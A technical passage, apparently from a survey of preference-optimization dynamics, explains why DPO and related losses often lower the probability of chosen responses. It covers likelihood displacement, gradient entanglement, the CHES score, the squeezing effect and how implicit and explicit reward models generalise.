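In practice, preference training often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses, although many writers describe it as raising the first and lowering the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, describes a DPO update this way. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the training set while the loss also falls. It occurs for a single pair when its chosen response ends up less probable than it was at the start.

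### What a large margin rules out

No probability exceeds 1, so no log-probability exceeds 0. If the log-probability margin of a pair is $M$, then

$$\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) = \log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - M \le -M.$$

With a margin of 10, the rejected response has a probability of at most 0.000045, and this probability goes to zero as the margin grows without limit. The chosen response's probability doesn't have to fall and can even approach 1, so a growing margin does not by itself imply displacement.

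For long responses, the bound hardly constrains an ordinary run. A 200-token rejected response with a log-probability of −139 already satisfies it for every margin up to 139. A more useful limit comes from how far the chosen response can rise. If its log-probability starts at $-a$, it can gain at most $a$ nats, so when the margin grows by $d$ nats, the rejected response must lose at least $d-a$. With $a=139$, the margin can grow by 50 nats without the rejected response becoming less likely. But if the chosen response is a short answer with a probability of 0.98, $a$ is only 0.02, and nearly all the growth has to come from lowering the rejected response's log-probability.

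### Averages over the reference model's own responses

More follows if both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference model. Theorists often make this assumption, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) does. Let $\ell(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response. Its average over samples from the reference model is a KL divergence with a minus sign:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\ell(y) = -K, \qquad K = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

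Labelling decides which of the two samples counts as chosen, but it doesn't change their sum, so $\mathbb{E}[\ell(y^+)+\ell(y^-)] = -2K$. Let $D=\mathbb{E}[\ell(y^+)-\ell(y^-)]$ be the mean difference of log-ratios, which for DPO is the mean reward margin divided by $\beta$. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(y^+) = \frac D2 - K, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\ell(y^-) = -\frac D2 - K.$$

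Chosen responses therefore lose log-probability on average exactly when $K$ exceeds half of $D$. $K$ is a divergence averaged over the reference model's responses, and it becomes large when the trained model stops producing responses that the reference model often produced. The RLHF objective penalises a different divergence, which is averaged over the trained model's responses.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses, A and B, a probability of one half each, and annotators always prefer A. When both samples are the same response, either copy can count as chosen.

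| Probability of A after training | $D/2$ | $K$ | Mean chosen log-ratio | Mean rejected log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.14 | +0.13 | −0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.51 | +0.04 | −1.06 |
| 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.61 | −0.47 | −2.76 |

A gains probability in every row, but the average chosen response loses probability in the last row. In a quarter of the pairs both samples are B, so the chosen response is B. Long responses are rarely identical, but pairs of two poor answers are common, and a model that learns to avoid poor answers will usually lower the probability of the better one too. "Chosen" only means the response beat one alternative, so a fall in the average chosen log-probability isn't always a bad sign.

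There is also a limit on how far this average can rise. Even a response that wins every comparison turns up as the chosen one at most twice as often as the reference model would produce it in a single sample. Writing $q$ for the distribution of chosen responses, we have $q\le2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(y^+) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

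If the mean reward margin is 5 and $\beta=0.1$, then $D$ is 50 nats, and a fall in the log-probability of the rejected responses must account for at least 49 of them on average. This bound holds for fresh pairs sampled from the reference model. On the training pairs, the chosen responses can gain much more, because a model can memorise those responses.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use the same average in *From r to Q* to argue that likelihoods should fall under DPO. They note that the average constrains all responses together and doesn't force the chosen ones to become less likely. They make a stronger claim about the common practice of fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If the reference model has learned the distribution of chosen responses exactly, then $q=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the mean chosen log-ratio is $-K$, and any change to the model lowers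 it.

Their experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries fits this account. When the model was fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fell while the margin between them grew. Without that fine-tuning, the average reward showed little trend and the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero.

DPO does not inevitably lower the probability of the chosen response, although *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument of this kind as showing that it does. Fine-tuning on a finite dataset does not reproduce the distribution of chosen responses exactly, and the probabilities of the chosen responses in the training set may still have plenty of room to rise.

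The identity also fails for off-policy data, where the reference model did not write the pairs, as with Olmo 3. If two such responses each have a log-probability of −139, both can gain 50 nats without noticeably lowering the probability of other responses.

### One training step on one pair

To see what pushes a particular response down, Yuan and colleagues calculate the effect of a single gradient step. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A DPO step on one pair changes the weights by $C(g^+-g^-)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the weights:

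$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) \approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big),$$
$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big).$$

The change in the margin is $C\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative. But the change in each response also depends on the other response's gradient, an effect that Yuan and colleagues call *gradient entanglement*. It leads to three cases, shown here with changes in units of $C$:

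| $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | Inner product | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The chosen response's probability falls when the inner product exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$, and the rejected response's probability rises when it exceeds $\|g^-\|^2$. These cannot both happen in the same step, because an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. If the gradients have equal length, neither can happen. So a step on a single pair lowers the probability of its chosen response only if the rejected gradient is longer and points in a similar enough direction. In the second row, the chosen response's probability falls because the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.83, which exceeds 2/3, the ratio of the chosen gradient's length to the rejected gradient's.

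The factor $C$ multiplies both changes, so adjusting $\beta$ or the learning rate can alter their size but not reverse their direction. Replacing the logistic loss with a hinge or squared loss on the same margin cannot reverse the direction either, except when a pair's margin exceeds the target of IPO's squared loss. $C$ is then negative, and both responses in a pair like the one in the second row gain probability while the margin shrinks.

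Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had a longer gradient than the chosen one, probably partly because well-predicted tokens have short gradients. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's output scores has a squared length between $(1-p)^2$ and $2(1-p)^2$, which is at most 0.02 for $p=0.9$ and at least 0.81 for $p=0.1$. Fine-tuning on chosen responses makes their tokens easier to predict and so shortens their gradients.

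*Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a related argument from the concavity of the logarithm. The same drop in probability changes the logarithm more when a response is already improbable, so the rejected term can come to dominate the loss. But training changes probabilities only by changing weights, so the lengths of the gradients are a more direct guide to the effect of a training step.

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured these quantities for Llama 3-8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback, after fine-tuning but before DPO. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs and smaller than $\|g^-\|^2$ for 81.7%. That 81.7% includes the 28.6% of pairs with a non-positive inner product, for which a small step must raise the chosen response's probability. A small step on a pair could therefore lower the probability of its chosen response in at most 53% of cases.

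In some pairs, the chosen and rejected responses were nearly or entirely identical. In one, both were "Female." When the two responses are identical, their gradients cancel, so the pair has no effect on the weights.

After DPO training, the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell on the test set too, so displacement carries over to new pairs.

### Shared words after the point of difference

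The inner product tends to be large when the two responses share much of their text. Pal and colleagues observed in 2024 that DPO lowered the probability of chosen responses when the two responses in a pair differed by only a few edits. Yuan and colleagues extend their analysis to show which tokens are responsible.

Take two responses that differ in one word in the middle, and treat the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens as the trainable quantities. Before the differing word, the gradients for the shared tokens cancel and nothing changes. At the differing word, let $p$ be the probability of the chosen word and $q$ that of the rejected one. A step raises the log-probability of the chosen word by $1-p+q$, in units of $C$. (Yuan and colleagues print $p$ and $q$ the other way round, but the change is non-negative in both versions.)

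After the differing word, both responses continue with the same token, but in different contexts. The loss pushes the token's score up after the chosen word and down after the rejected word. Suppose the model gives the token a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.6 after the rejected one, and only one other token is possible in each context. The upward push on the token's score is then 0.1 and the downward push is 0.4.

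If the two contexts share their scores completely, the net push is −0.3, and the token's log-probability falls by 0.06 after the chosen word and by 0.24 after the rejected word. With $p=q$, the chosen word's log-probability rises by 1, so about 17 such tokens after it cancel the gain. A longer shared ending makes the chosen response as a whole less probable.

The direction of this effect depends on whether the model predicts the shared text better after the chosen word than after the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues assume it does, following Pal and colleagues. That assumption is plausible if the model has been fine-tuned on chosen responses, but not guaranteed. If we swap the 0.9 and the 0.6, the shared token becomes more probable in both contexts. In real networks, a change in one context also carries over only partly to another.

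Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 Small with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected response the opposite one. They varied the text around the label:

| Format of the response | Log-probability of the chosen response |
|---|---|
| "Positive." | rose |
| "Positive sentiment." | fell |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | fell further |

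The cosine between the two gradients soon became negative for the one-word labels and stayed negative. It was positive for the longer formats, and largest for the one with the longest ending. In a fourth format, which had shared words before and after the label, the token-level gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were much more alike, in some cases almost parallel.

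The experiment supports the account of shared words better than it supports the one-step formula. In the two formats with shared endings, the chosen responses lost probability even though the inner product stayed below the level at which the formula predicts a loss. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Another possible reason is that every tweet in a format had the same two responses, so a training step on one tweet also changed the probabilities of the responses to the others. The formula covers a single pair and doesn't account for this effect.

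The chosen response can also lose probability when the two responses share no text. In the theory, the probability of a one-token chosen response should not fall when only the output layer is trainable, since $1-p+q$ is never negative. Razin and colleagues instead trained whole models, using a single prompt per run and one-token responses such as "Yes", "No" and "Never". For each combination of model and token pair, they measured the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training and averaged it over ten prompts. The averages they report range from 0.21 to 0.96. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03.

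Similar falls also occurred in experiments on base models without prior fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO. Displacement therefore does not require several training pairs, a shared ending or prior fine-tuning on chosen responses, although each may make it worse. If training can also change the model's internal representations, the geometry of the token embeddings can be enough to cause displacement.

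### How the loss changes the balance

DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with equal strength. Other losses use different strengths, say $d^+$ and $d^-$, and the change in the weights is then proportional to $d^+g^+-d^-g^-$. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive when such a loss avoids both unwanted outcomes. If the cosine $\rho$ between the gradients is positive, the chosen response does not fall and the rejected response does not rise as long as

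$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|} \;\le\; \frac{d^+}{d^-} \;\le\; \frac1\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}.$$

For the pair whose gradients have squared lengths 4 (chosen) and 9 (rejected) and an inner product of 5, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only if the ratio $d^+/d^-$ is between 1.25 and 1.8. DPO has a ratio of 1, so both responses fall. A hinge loss with an added term of strength $\lambda$ that raises the chosen log-probability has a ratio of $1+\lambda$ below the hinge's threshold. It would move the two responses in the intended directions for $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 0.8, and would raise both above 0.8. The range narrows as the gradients become more closely aligned. Chen and colleagues found that the cosine between the gradients was typically positive when they fine-tuned Pythia, Mistral and Qwen models.

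Yuan and colleagues compared several losses by training Mistral 7B on preferences between Reddit summaries. Under DPO and R-DPO, a variant with a length penalty, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected summaries tended to fall. Under SimPO and a length-normalised version of IPO, the average log-probability per token fell for both.

The chosen summaries became more probable under SLiC, CPO, RRHF and DPOP, the remedy that Pal and colleagues proposed. These four losses explicitly reward increases in the chosen response's probability or penalise decreases. SPPO, which sets a target for each response rather than for the gap between them, made the chosen summaries more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

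These results agree with the condition on $d^+/d^-$, but most of them test it only weakly, since we would expect a loss that rewards probable chosen responses to raise their probability whatever the gradients look like. Chen and colleagues test the condition more closely by tracking the ratio and its limits during training. Under CPO, the ratio often reached or passed the upper limit, and the probabilities of both responses tended to rise, as the condition predicts. They present the condition as a guide to the direction of change at each moment, not as a forecast of a whole run.

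### Winning rates and the influence of other pairs

The same response can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. According to a theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a small DPO step raises a response if the response wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model's current implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the response wins a smaller share. The predicted share is the response's average Bradley-Terry probability of winning those comparisons.

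At the start of DPO all implicit rewards are zero, so every implied win rate is one half. In the earlier example of four ranked responses that yield six pairs, the responses win 3, 2, 1 and 0 of their three comparisons. The top two should therefore rise and the bottom two should fall, even though the third was chosen over the fourth.

The rule agrees with the identity for pairs from the reference model, where chosen responses of middling quality can also lose probability for good reason. But it cannot explain displacement in a dataset where each response appears only once. There, the chosen response has a winning rate of 100%, which is above the implied rate, so its probability should never fall. In their proof, Kim and colleagues calculate the change in each response's probability from that response's own gradient and leave out the inner products with the gradients of other responses. The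 theorem therefore describes what DPO would do if the model learned about each response separately.

In a real model, a step on a batch changes the chosen response of pair $j$ by approximately

$$\sum_i C_i\,\langle g_j^+,\; g_i^+-g_i^-\rangle,$$

where the sum runs over all pairs in the batch. The term with $i=j$ is the effect of the pair on itself, and the other terms can outweigh it.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 64 prompts. Each prompt had a chosen response, a rejected response, a lightly edited copy of the chosen response, and an unrelated response. A gradient step on a single pair of chosen and rejected responses made the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less probable. The edited copy also became more probable, and the unrelated response's probability barely changed. But when they took one step on the whole batch, many of the chosen responses became less probable.

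## Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one. If training makes both the chosen and the rejected response less probable, the other responses must together gain exactly what these two lose. In Policy 2 of the earlier toy example, the gain went to C. Which responses gain depends on how the model's weights link them to the pair, because the loss function does not determine it.

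A long response has so little probability that it can lose only a tiny amount. But the same weight change also alters the next-token probabilities in every other response, and those shifts can be large. They are easiest to follow when each response is a single token.

### How one pair moves every token

To predict the next token, a language model converts the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. It has an output vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, and the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$ is that token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

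Razin and colleagues analyze training on one prompt whose chosen and rejected responses are each one token long, treating both $h$ and the output vectors as trainable. A small step adds a multiple of $h$ to the chosen token's output vector $W_+$ and subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's vector $W_-$, which raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one. The step also moves $h$ in the direction $W_+-W_-$, which changes the score of every token in the vocabulary.

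With $p$ and $q$ for the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens, the chosen log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$\underbrace{(1-p+q)\,\|h\|^2}_{\text{output vectors}}+\underbrace{\big\langle W_+-\bar W,\;W_+-W_-\big\rangle}_{\text{hidden embedding}},\qquad \bar W=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,W_z.$$

The first term is never negative, but the second is negative when the average output vector $\bar W$, weighted by the model's current probabilities, lies further along the direction $W_+-W_-$ than the chosen token's vector does. This can happen when the chosen and rejected vectors are similar, because subtracting one from the other removes most of what is specific to the chosen token.

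For tokens outside the pair, the change in log-probability is proportional to $\langle W_z,W_+-W_-\rangle$ plus a term that is the same for all of them. The tokens whose vectors align best with $W_+-W_-$ therefore gain the most, regardless of what they mean.

Suppose that the vocabulary consists of "No" with output vector $(1,0)$, "Never" with $(2,1)$ and "Yes" with $(-1,0)$. "No" and "Never" point in similar directions and "Yes" points away from both. The chosen token is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", so the difference is $(-1,-1)$. Its inner product is −1 with "No", −3 with "Never" and +1 with "Yes". If we start from $h=(2,-4)$, keep the output vectors fixed and move $h$ by $s$ times the difference, the probabilities change as follows:

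| $s$ | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" | Log-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.00004 | 0.881 | 8 |

The margin grows throughout, so the DPO loss keeps falling. The probability of "No" rises at first, while "Never" still has probability to lose, and then falls as probability shifts to "Yes", the opposite answer. Training the output vectors as well would counteract this shift, and the outcome would depend on which effect was larger.

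### One prompt, one pair

Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement *benign* if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing, and *catastrophic* if those responses are substantially worse.

In the one-prompt experiments from the previous section, Razin and colleagues asked the model whether it would say a certain statement, which expresses or rejects the view that the ends justify the means. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning, each run took 100 DPO steps with $\beta=0.1$. They did ten runs for each combination of model and token pair and discarded any in which the loss rose at some step.

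The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, and the tokens whose probability rose most on average between the start and step 100. An underscore marks a leading space, and a word with a leading space is a different token from the same word without one.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest drop | Largest gains by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | _Yes 0.60, Yes 0.18 |
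| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | _No 0.44, _no 0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes 0.71, _Yes 0.19 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No 0.84, no 0.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | _yes 0.69, yes 0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure 0.86, sure 0.01 |

These drops are measured from a peak reached during training. In four of the six combinations, the chosen token was on average more probable after 100 steps than at the start, so these runs are not displacement under Razin and colleagues' own definition, which compares the start with the end. In the other two, probability had shifted to different spellings of the chosen word. That shift is harmless to a reader, though it would look alarming on a plot of chosen log-probabilities.

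The catastrophic cases come mostly from the early steps. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average within five steps, in all eight usable runs. The prompts were statements arguing that the ends justify the means, so the model became more likely to endorse what it was learning to reject. By step 25, the probability of the token "no" with a leading space had risen by 0.90.

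IPO, run at a tenth of the learning rate, went through the same sequence more slowly. The probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.50 by step 25, and that of "no" with a leading space had risen by 0.94 by step 100. Ordinary preference training uses each prompt only one to three times, so the early phase may be more relevant.

The evidence of catastrophic displacement is weaker when Llama-3-8B is trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes". "Maybe", "No", "Never" and "Perhaps" were each among the three tokens that gained the most probability at step 5 in only one of five usable runs.

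The output vectors partly explain where the probability goes. In all six combinations, the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors was more perpendicular to the chosen vector than along it, which allows unrelated or opposite tokens to gain probability. In OLMo-1B, the difference between "No" and "Never" had a component of length 1.62 along "No" and one of 2.26 perpendicular to it. But this measurement does not predict the size of the drop across models. In Gemma-2B, the same two components were 0.16 and 3.14, yet the drop was the smallest of the six. The full formula also includes the length of $h$ and the vectors of all other probable tokens.

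### A similarity score for longer responses

A response of many tokens has a hidden embedding at every position. Razin and colleagues show that the change in the chosen log-probability then also depends on inner products between the embeddings of the chosen response and those of the rejected one, and among the chosen response's own embeddings. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. On average more than 69% of these coefficients were positive in their models and datasets, so they replaced them all with 1. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

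$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the chosen and the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen log-probability. The formula has the same shape as the gradient condition of the previous section, with summed embeddings in place of gradients, but computing it takes only one forward pass per response.

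To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, a set of human preferences. From each ranking they took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles, and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each subset separately. Each run made one pass over its subset in batches of 32, which is only 16 updates. On UltraFeedback, the subsets' order by CHES score exactly matched their order by change in chosen log-probability. Chosen responses lost a great deal of log-probability in the highest-scoring subsets and gained in the lowest-scoring ones. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

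They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity. One was the edit distance between the responses, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign. The other was the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings. Neither identified the harmful pairs. In nearly all of the subsets selected with these measures, the chosen responses gained log-probability, and the few losses were small. A small edit distance can cause displacement in a controlled experiment, as it did with the sentiment labels, without being a good predictor of it in an ordinary dataset.

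CHES partly measures length. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so the sums grow as responses get longer. If every embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with a 100-token chosen response and a 150-token rejected one would score $100\times150-100^2=5{,}000$, and swapping the labels would give −7,500. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. The test did not compare CHES with the difference in length alone, so it is unclear how much the embeddings add. Razin and colleagues also defined a version that averages the embeddings instead of summing them, and used it to filter data in their experiment on refusals.

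CHES predicts how much probability the chosen response loses but not where it goes. A corresponding formula exists for any third response, but the signs of its coefficients vary between responses, and Razin and colleagues do not determine which responses gain in general.

Their formula for several prompts shows that some of the lost probability can go to the chosen responses of other pairs, even when the pairs do not contradict each other. Suppose the chosen answer to one prompt is "Sure", and another pair in the dataset prefers "Yes" to "No". If the model currently gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.05 on the first prompt, training on the second pair pushes "Sure" down on that prompt with a relative strength of $0.30-0.05=0.25$, and pushes "Yes" up. This happens whenever the hidden embeddings of the two prompts have a positive inner product, as they did for all the prompts in the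 one-token experiments.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, proposed a different account, which starts from the softmax. They consider what happens when training pushes a single token down. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of token $r$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_r=-\eta\,(1-p_r),\qquad \Delta z_j=+\eta\,p_j\quad\text{for every other token } j,$$

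where $\eta$ is the step size and the $p$'s are the current probabilities. Every other score rises in proportion to the token's own probability, so the most probable token gets the largest boost. When $r$ is already improbable, it has little probability to give up, and the leading token gains mainly at the expense of the others. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*.

Take four tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step with $\eta=1$:

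| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.253 | 0.442 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D frees only 0.008 of probability, but A gains 0.083. The rest comes from B and C, which the step did not target. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of every other token. For small steps, another token $j$ gains when $p_j+p_r$ exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.458 here, where $p_r$ is the probability of the token being pushed down. Only A meets this condition when D is pushed down ($p_r=0.01$), while every other token meets it when A is pushed down ($p_r=0.60$).

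Mouiche and Bahi reproduced the effect in a softmax with no neural network behind it, which confirms that it doesn't depend on features specific to language models. It also occurs outside preference training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget selected material, relies on the same kind of downward push.

DPO does little to prevent squeezing at the start of training. Its weight on a pair depends on the change from the reference model, so a rejected response that was already improbable still gets the full initial weight. Such responses are common in off-policy data. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on vision-language models, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives" whose gradients DPO's weighting often fails to suppress. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that displacement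 is concentrated on outlier tokens and that updates that correct it act mostly on low-likelihood tokens.

Squeezing and the output-vector account differ on which token gains the lost probability. Squeezing moves it to the token that is already most probable, so whether the effect is benign depends on how good that token is. Under the output-vector account, it can go to a token that had almost no probability at first. The Llama-3-8B runs where "Yes" was preferred to "No" fit the output-vector account better. At its peak, "Yes" had an average probability of 0.99, which left 0.01 for all other tokens. Squeezing should have kept "Yes" the most probable, but "yes" with a leading space ended up with most of the probability.

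### Growth along high-curvature directions

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, describe squeezing in more detail. Like Ren and Sutherland, they keep the hidden embedding fixed. They follow the residual $g$, the vector of current probabilities minus a vector that is 1 at the targeted token and 0 elsewhere. For a small step,

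$$g_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta\,\|h\|^2H)\,g_t,\qquad H=\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf p)-\mathbf p\mathbf p^\top,$$

where $\mathbf p$ is the vector of probabilities. The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. For a chosen token $\eta$ is positive, and the residual shrinks fastest along the directions in which $H$ has large eigenvalues. A push down on a rejected token amounts to a negative $\eta$, so the residual grows, and grows fastest along those same directions.

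With three tokens at 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the two nonzero eigenvalues of $H$ are 0.47 and 0.015. The first corresponds to a direction that almost entirely exchanges probability between the two likely tokens, and the second to one that moves probability into or out of the unlikely token. If training pushes down the unlikely token with $|\eta|\,\|h\|^2=0.1$, the residual grows by 4.7% in the first direction and by 0.15% in the second. The most likely token gains about 0.0059, of which 0.0044 comes from the second most likely token and only 0.0015 from the unlikely one.

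Luo and colleagues present this as the source of the squeezing effect, but it is better seen as a more detailed description of the same mechanism, because $H$ is the matrix that converts small changes in scores into changes in probabilities. The description is still useful because it suggests that penalising curvature should reduce squeezing, which is the idea behind the sharpness-aware training they propose.

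They tested the squeezing explanation on a toy problem with three classes. They first trained on class 0, to imitate supervised fine-tuning, and then pushed down class 1. Class 2 also lost probability, though the updates did not target it, and only class 0 gained. They also tracked the log-probability of the model's most confident response while training GPT-2 on WebGPT Comparisons, a set of preferences between answers to questions, and Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries. It rose under ordinary DPO, as squeezing predicts.

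### Why one-token pairs behave well in one proof and badly in experiments

Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one when each is a single token. Razin and colleagues saw one-token chosen responses lose most of their probability. The two results differ both in the parameters that training can change and in the starting distribution:

| Analysis | What training changes | Starting distribution | Chosen token |
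|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' theorem | output vectors only | equal over $M$ tokens | rises |
| Razin and colleagues' linear case | output vectors only | any | never falls |
| Razin and colleagues' main theorem | output vectors and hidden embedding | any | can rise or fall |
| Razin and colleagues' experiments | the whole model | that of a trained language model | falls by 0.21 to 0.96 at some stage |

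The second row shows that the important difference is whether the hidden embedding can move. When it is fixed, only the first term of Razin and colleagues' formula remains, and that term is never negative, whatever the starting distribution. Yuan and colleagues' result is the special case $p=q=1/M$. In their calculation, the chosen gradient has squared length $\frac{M-1}{M}\|h\|^2$ and its inner product with the rejected gradient is $-\frac1M\|h\|^2$, so the chosen token gains in proportion to the difference, $\|h\|^2$. The equal starting probabilities only simplify the algebra. In training on one pair, a one-token response can be displaced only if the hidden embedding moves.

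DPO raises the chosen token's score as well as lowering the rejected token's, which also limits what squeezing can explain. Ren and Sutherland suggested squeezing as the cause of likelihood displacement, and Luo and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. With a fixed hidden embedding and one-token responses, the chosen score rises by $\eta$, the rejected score falls by $\eta$, and the changes to every other score cancel out. In the four-token example, suppose B is chosen and D is rejected. After a step with $\eta=1$, B rises from 0.30 to 0.54, and A, which squeezing would have favoured, falls from 0.60 to 0.40.

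The two pushes cancel only when they act on the same next-token distribution, and in longer responses they mostly don't. If two 200-token responses differ from the first token on, they share a context only at that token. At the other 199 positions, nothing offsets the push against the rejected token. Squeezing there makes the most probable continuation even more probable, and shared weights can carry that change into the contexts of the chosen response. The rise of the most confident responses in GPT-2 and Pythia is consistent with this, but it isn't decisive, because the hidden embeddings could also change in those runs.

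## Ranking responses when the wording or the subject changes

Developers usually also use a reward model on data unlike the pairs it learned from, such as responses from newer models, prompts about other subjects and answers in other languages. Margin bounds apply only to new pairs from the training distribution, so they do not cover these cases.

Whether a wide training margin helps when the wording or subject changes depends on the model's features. In a model that is linear in its weights, an unseen pair's margin is a weighted sum of the inner products between its features and those of the training pairs. If these inner products are all zero, the unseen pair's margin is also zero, however wide the training margins are. Explicit and implicit reward models have different features, so they can rank unfamiliar responses very differently even when they start from the same language model and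 learn from the same pairs.

### Explicit and implicit rewards on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, fine-tuned Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B as reward models of both types. Each model learned from one dataset: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena, which records users' votes between two chatbots. They then measured ranking accuracy by reward on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. These are the accuracies averaged over the three models:

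| Training set | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

The implicit and explicit models were about equally accurate on the dataset they had trained on, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Lin and colleagues report that, under shift, the implicit models were less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. Held-out accuracy on the training dataset did not predict which type would do better elsewhere. For example, when trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit Gemma-7B was more accurate than the explicit one on that dataset (75.3% to 71.7%) but less accurate on the others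 (66.3% to 68.3%).

Exceptions included the implicit Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena, which was about a point ahead on two other general chat datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. When trained on HH-RLHF, it was about five points behind on both Nectar and Chatbot Arena.

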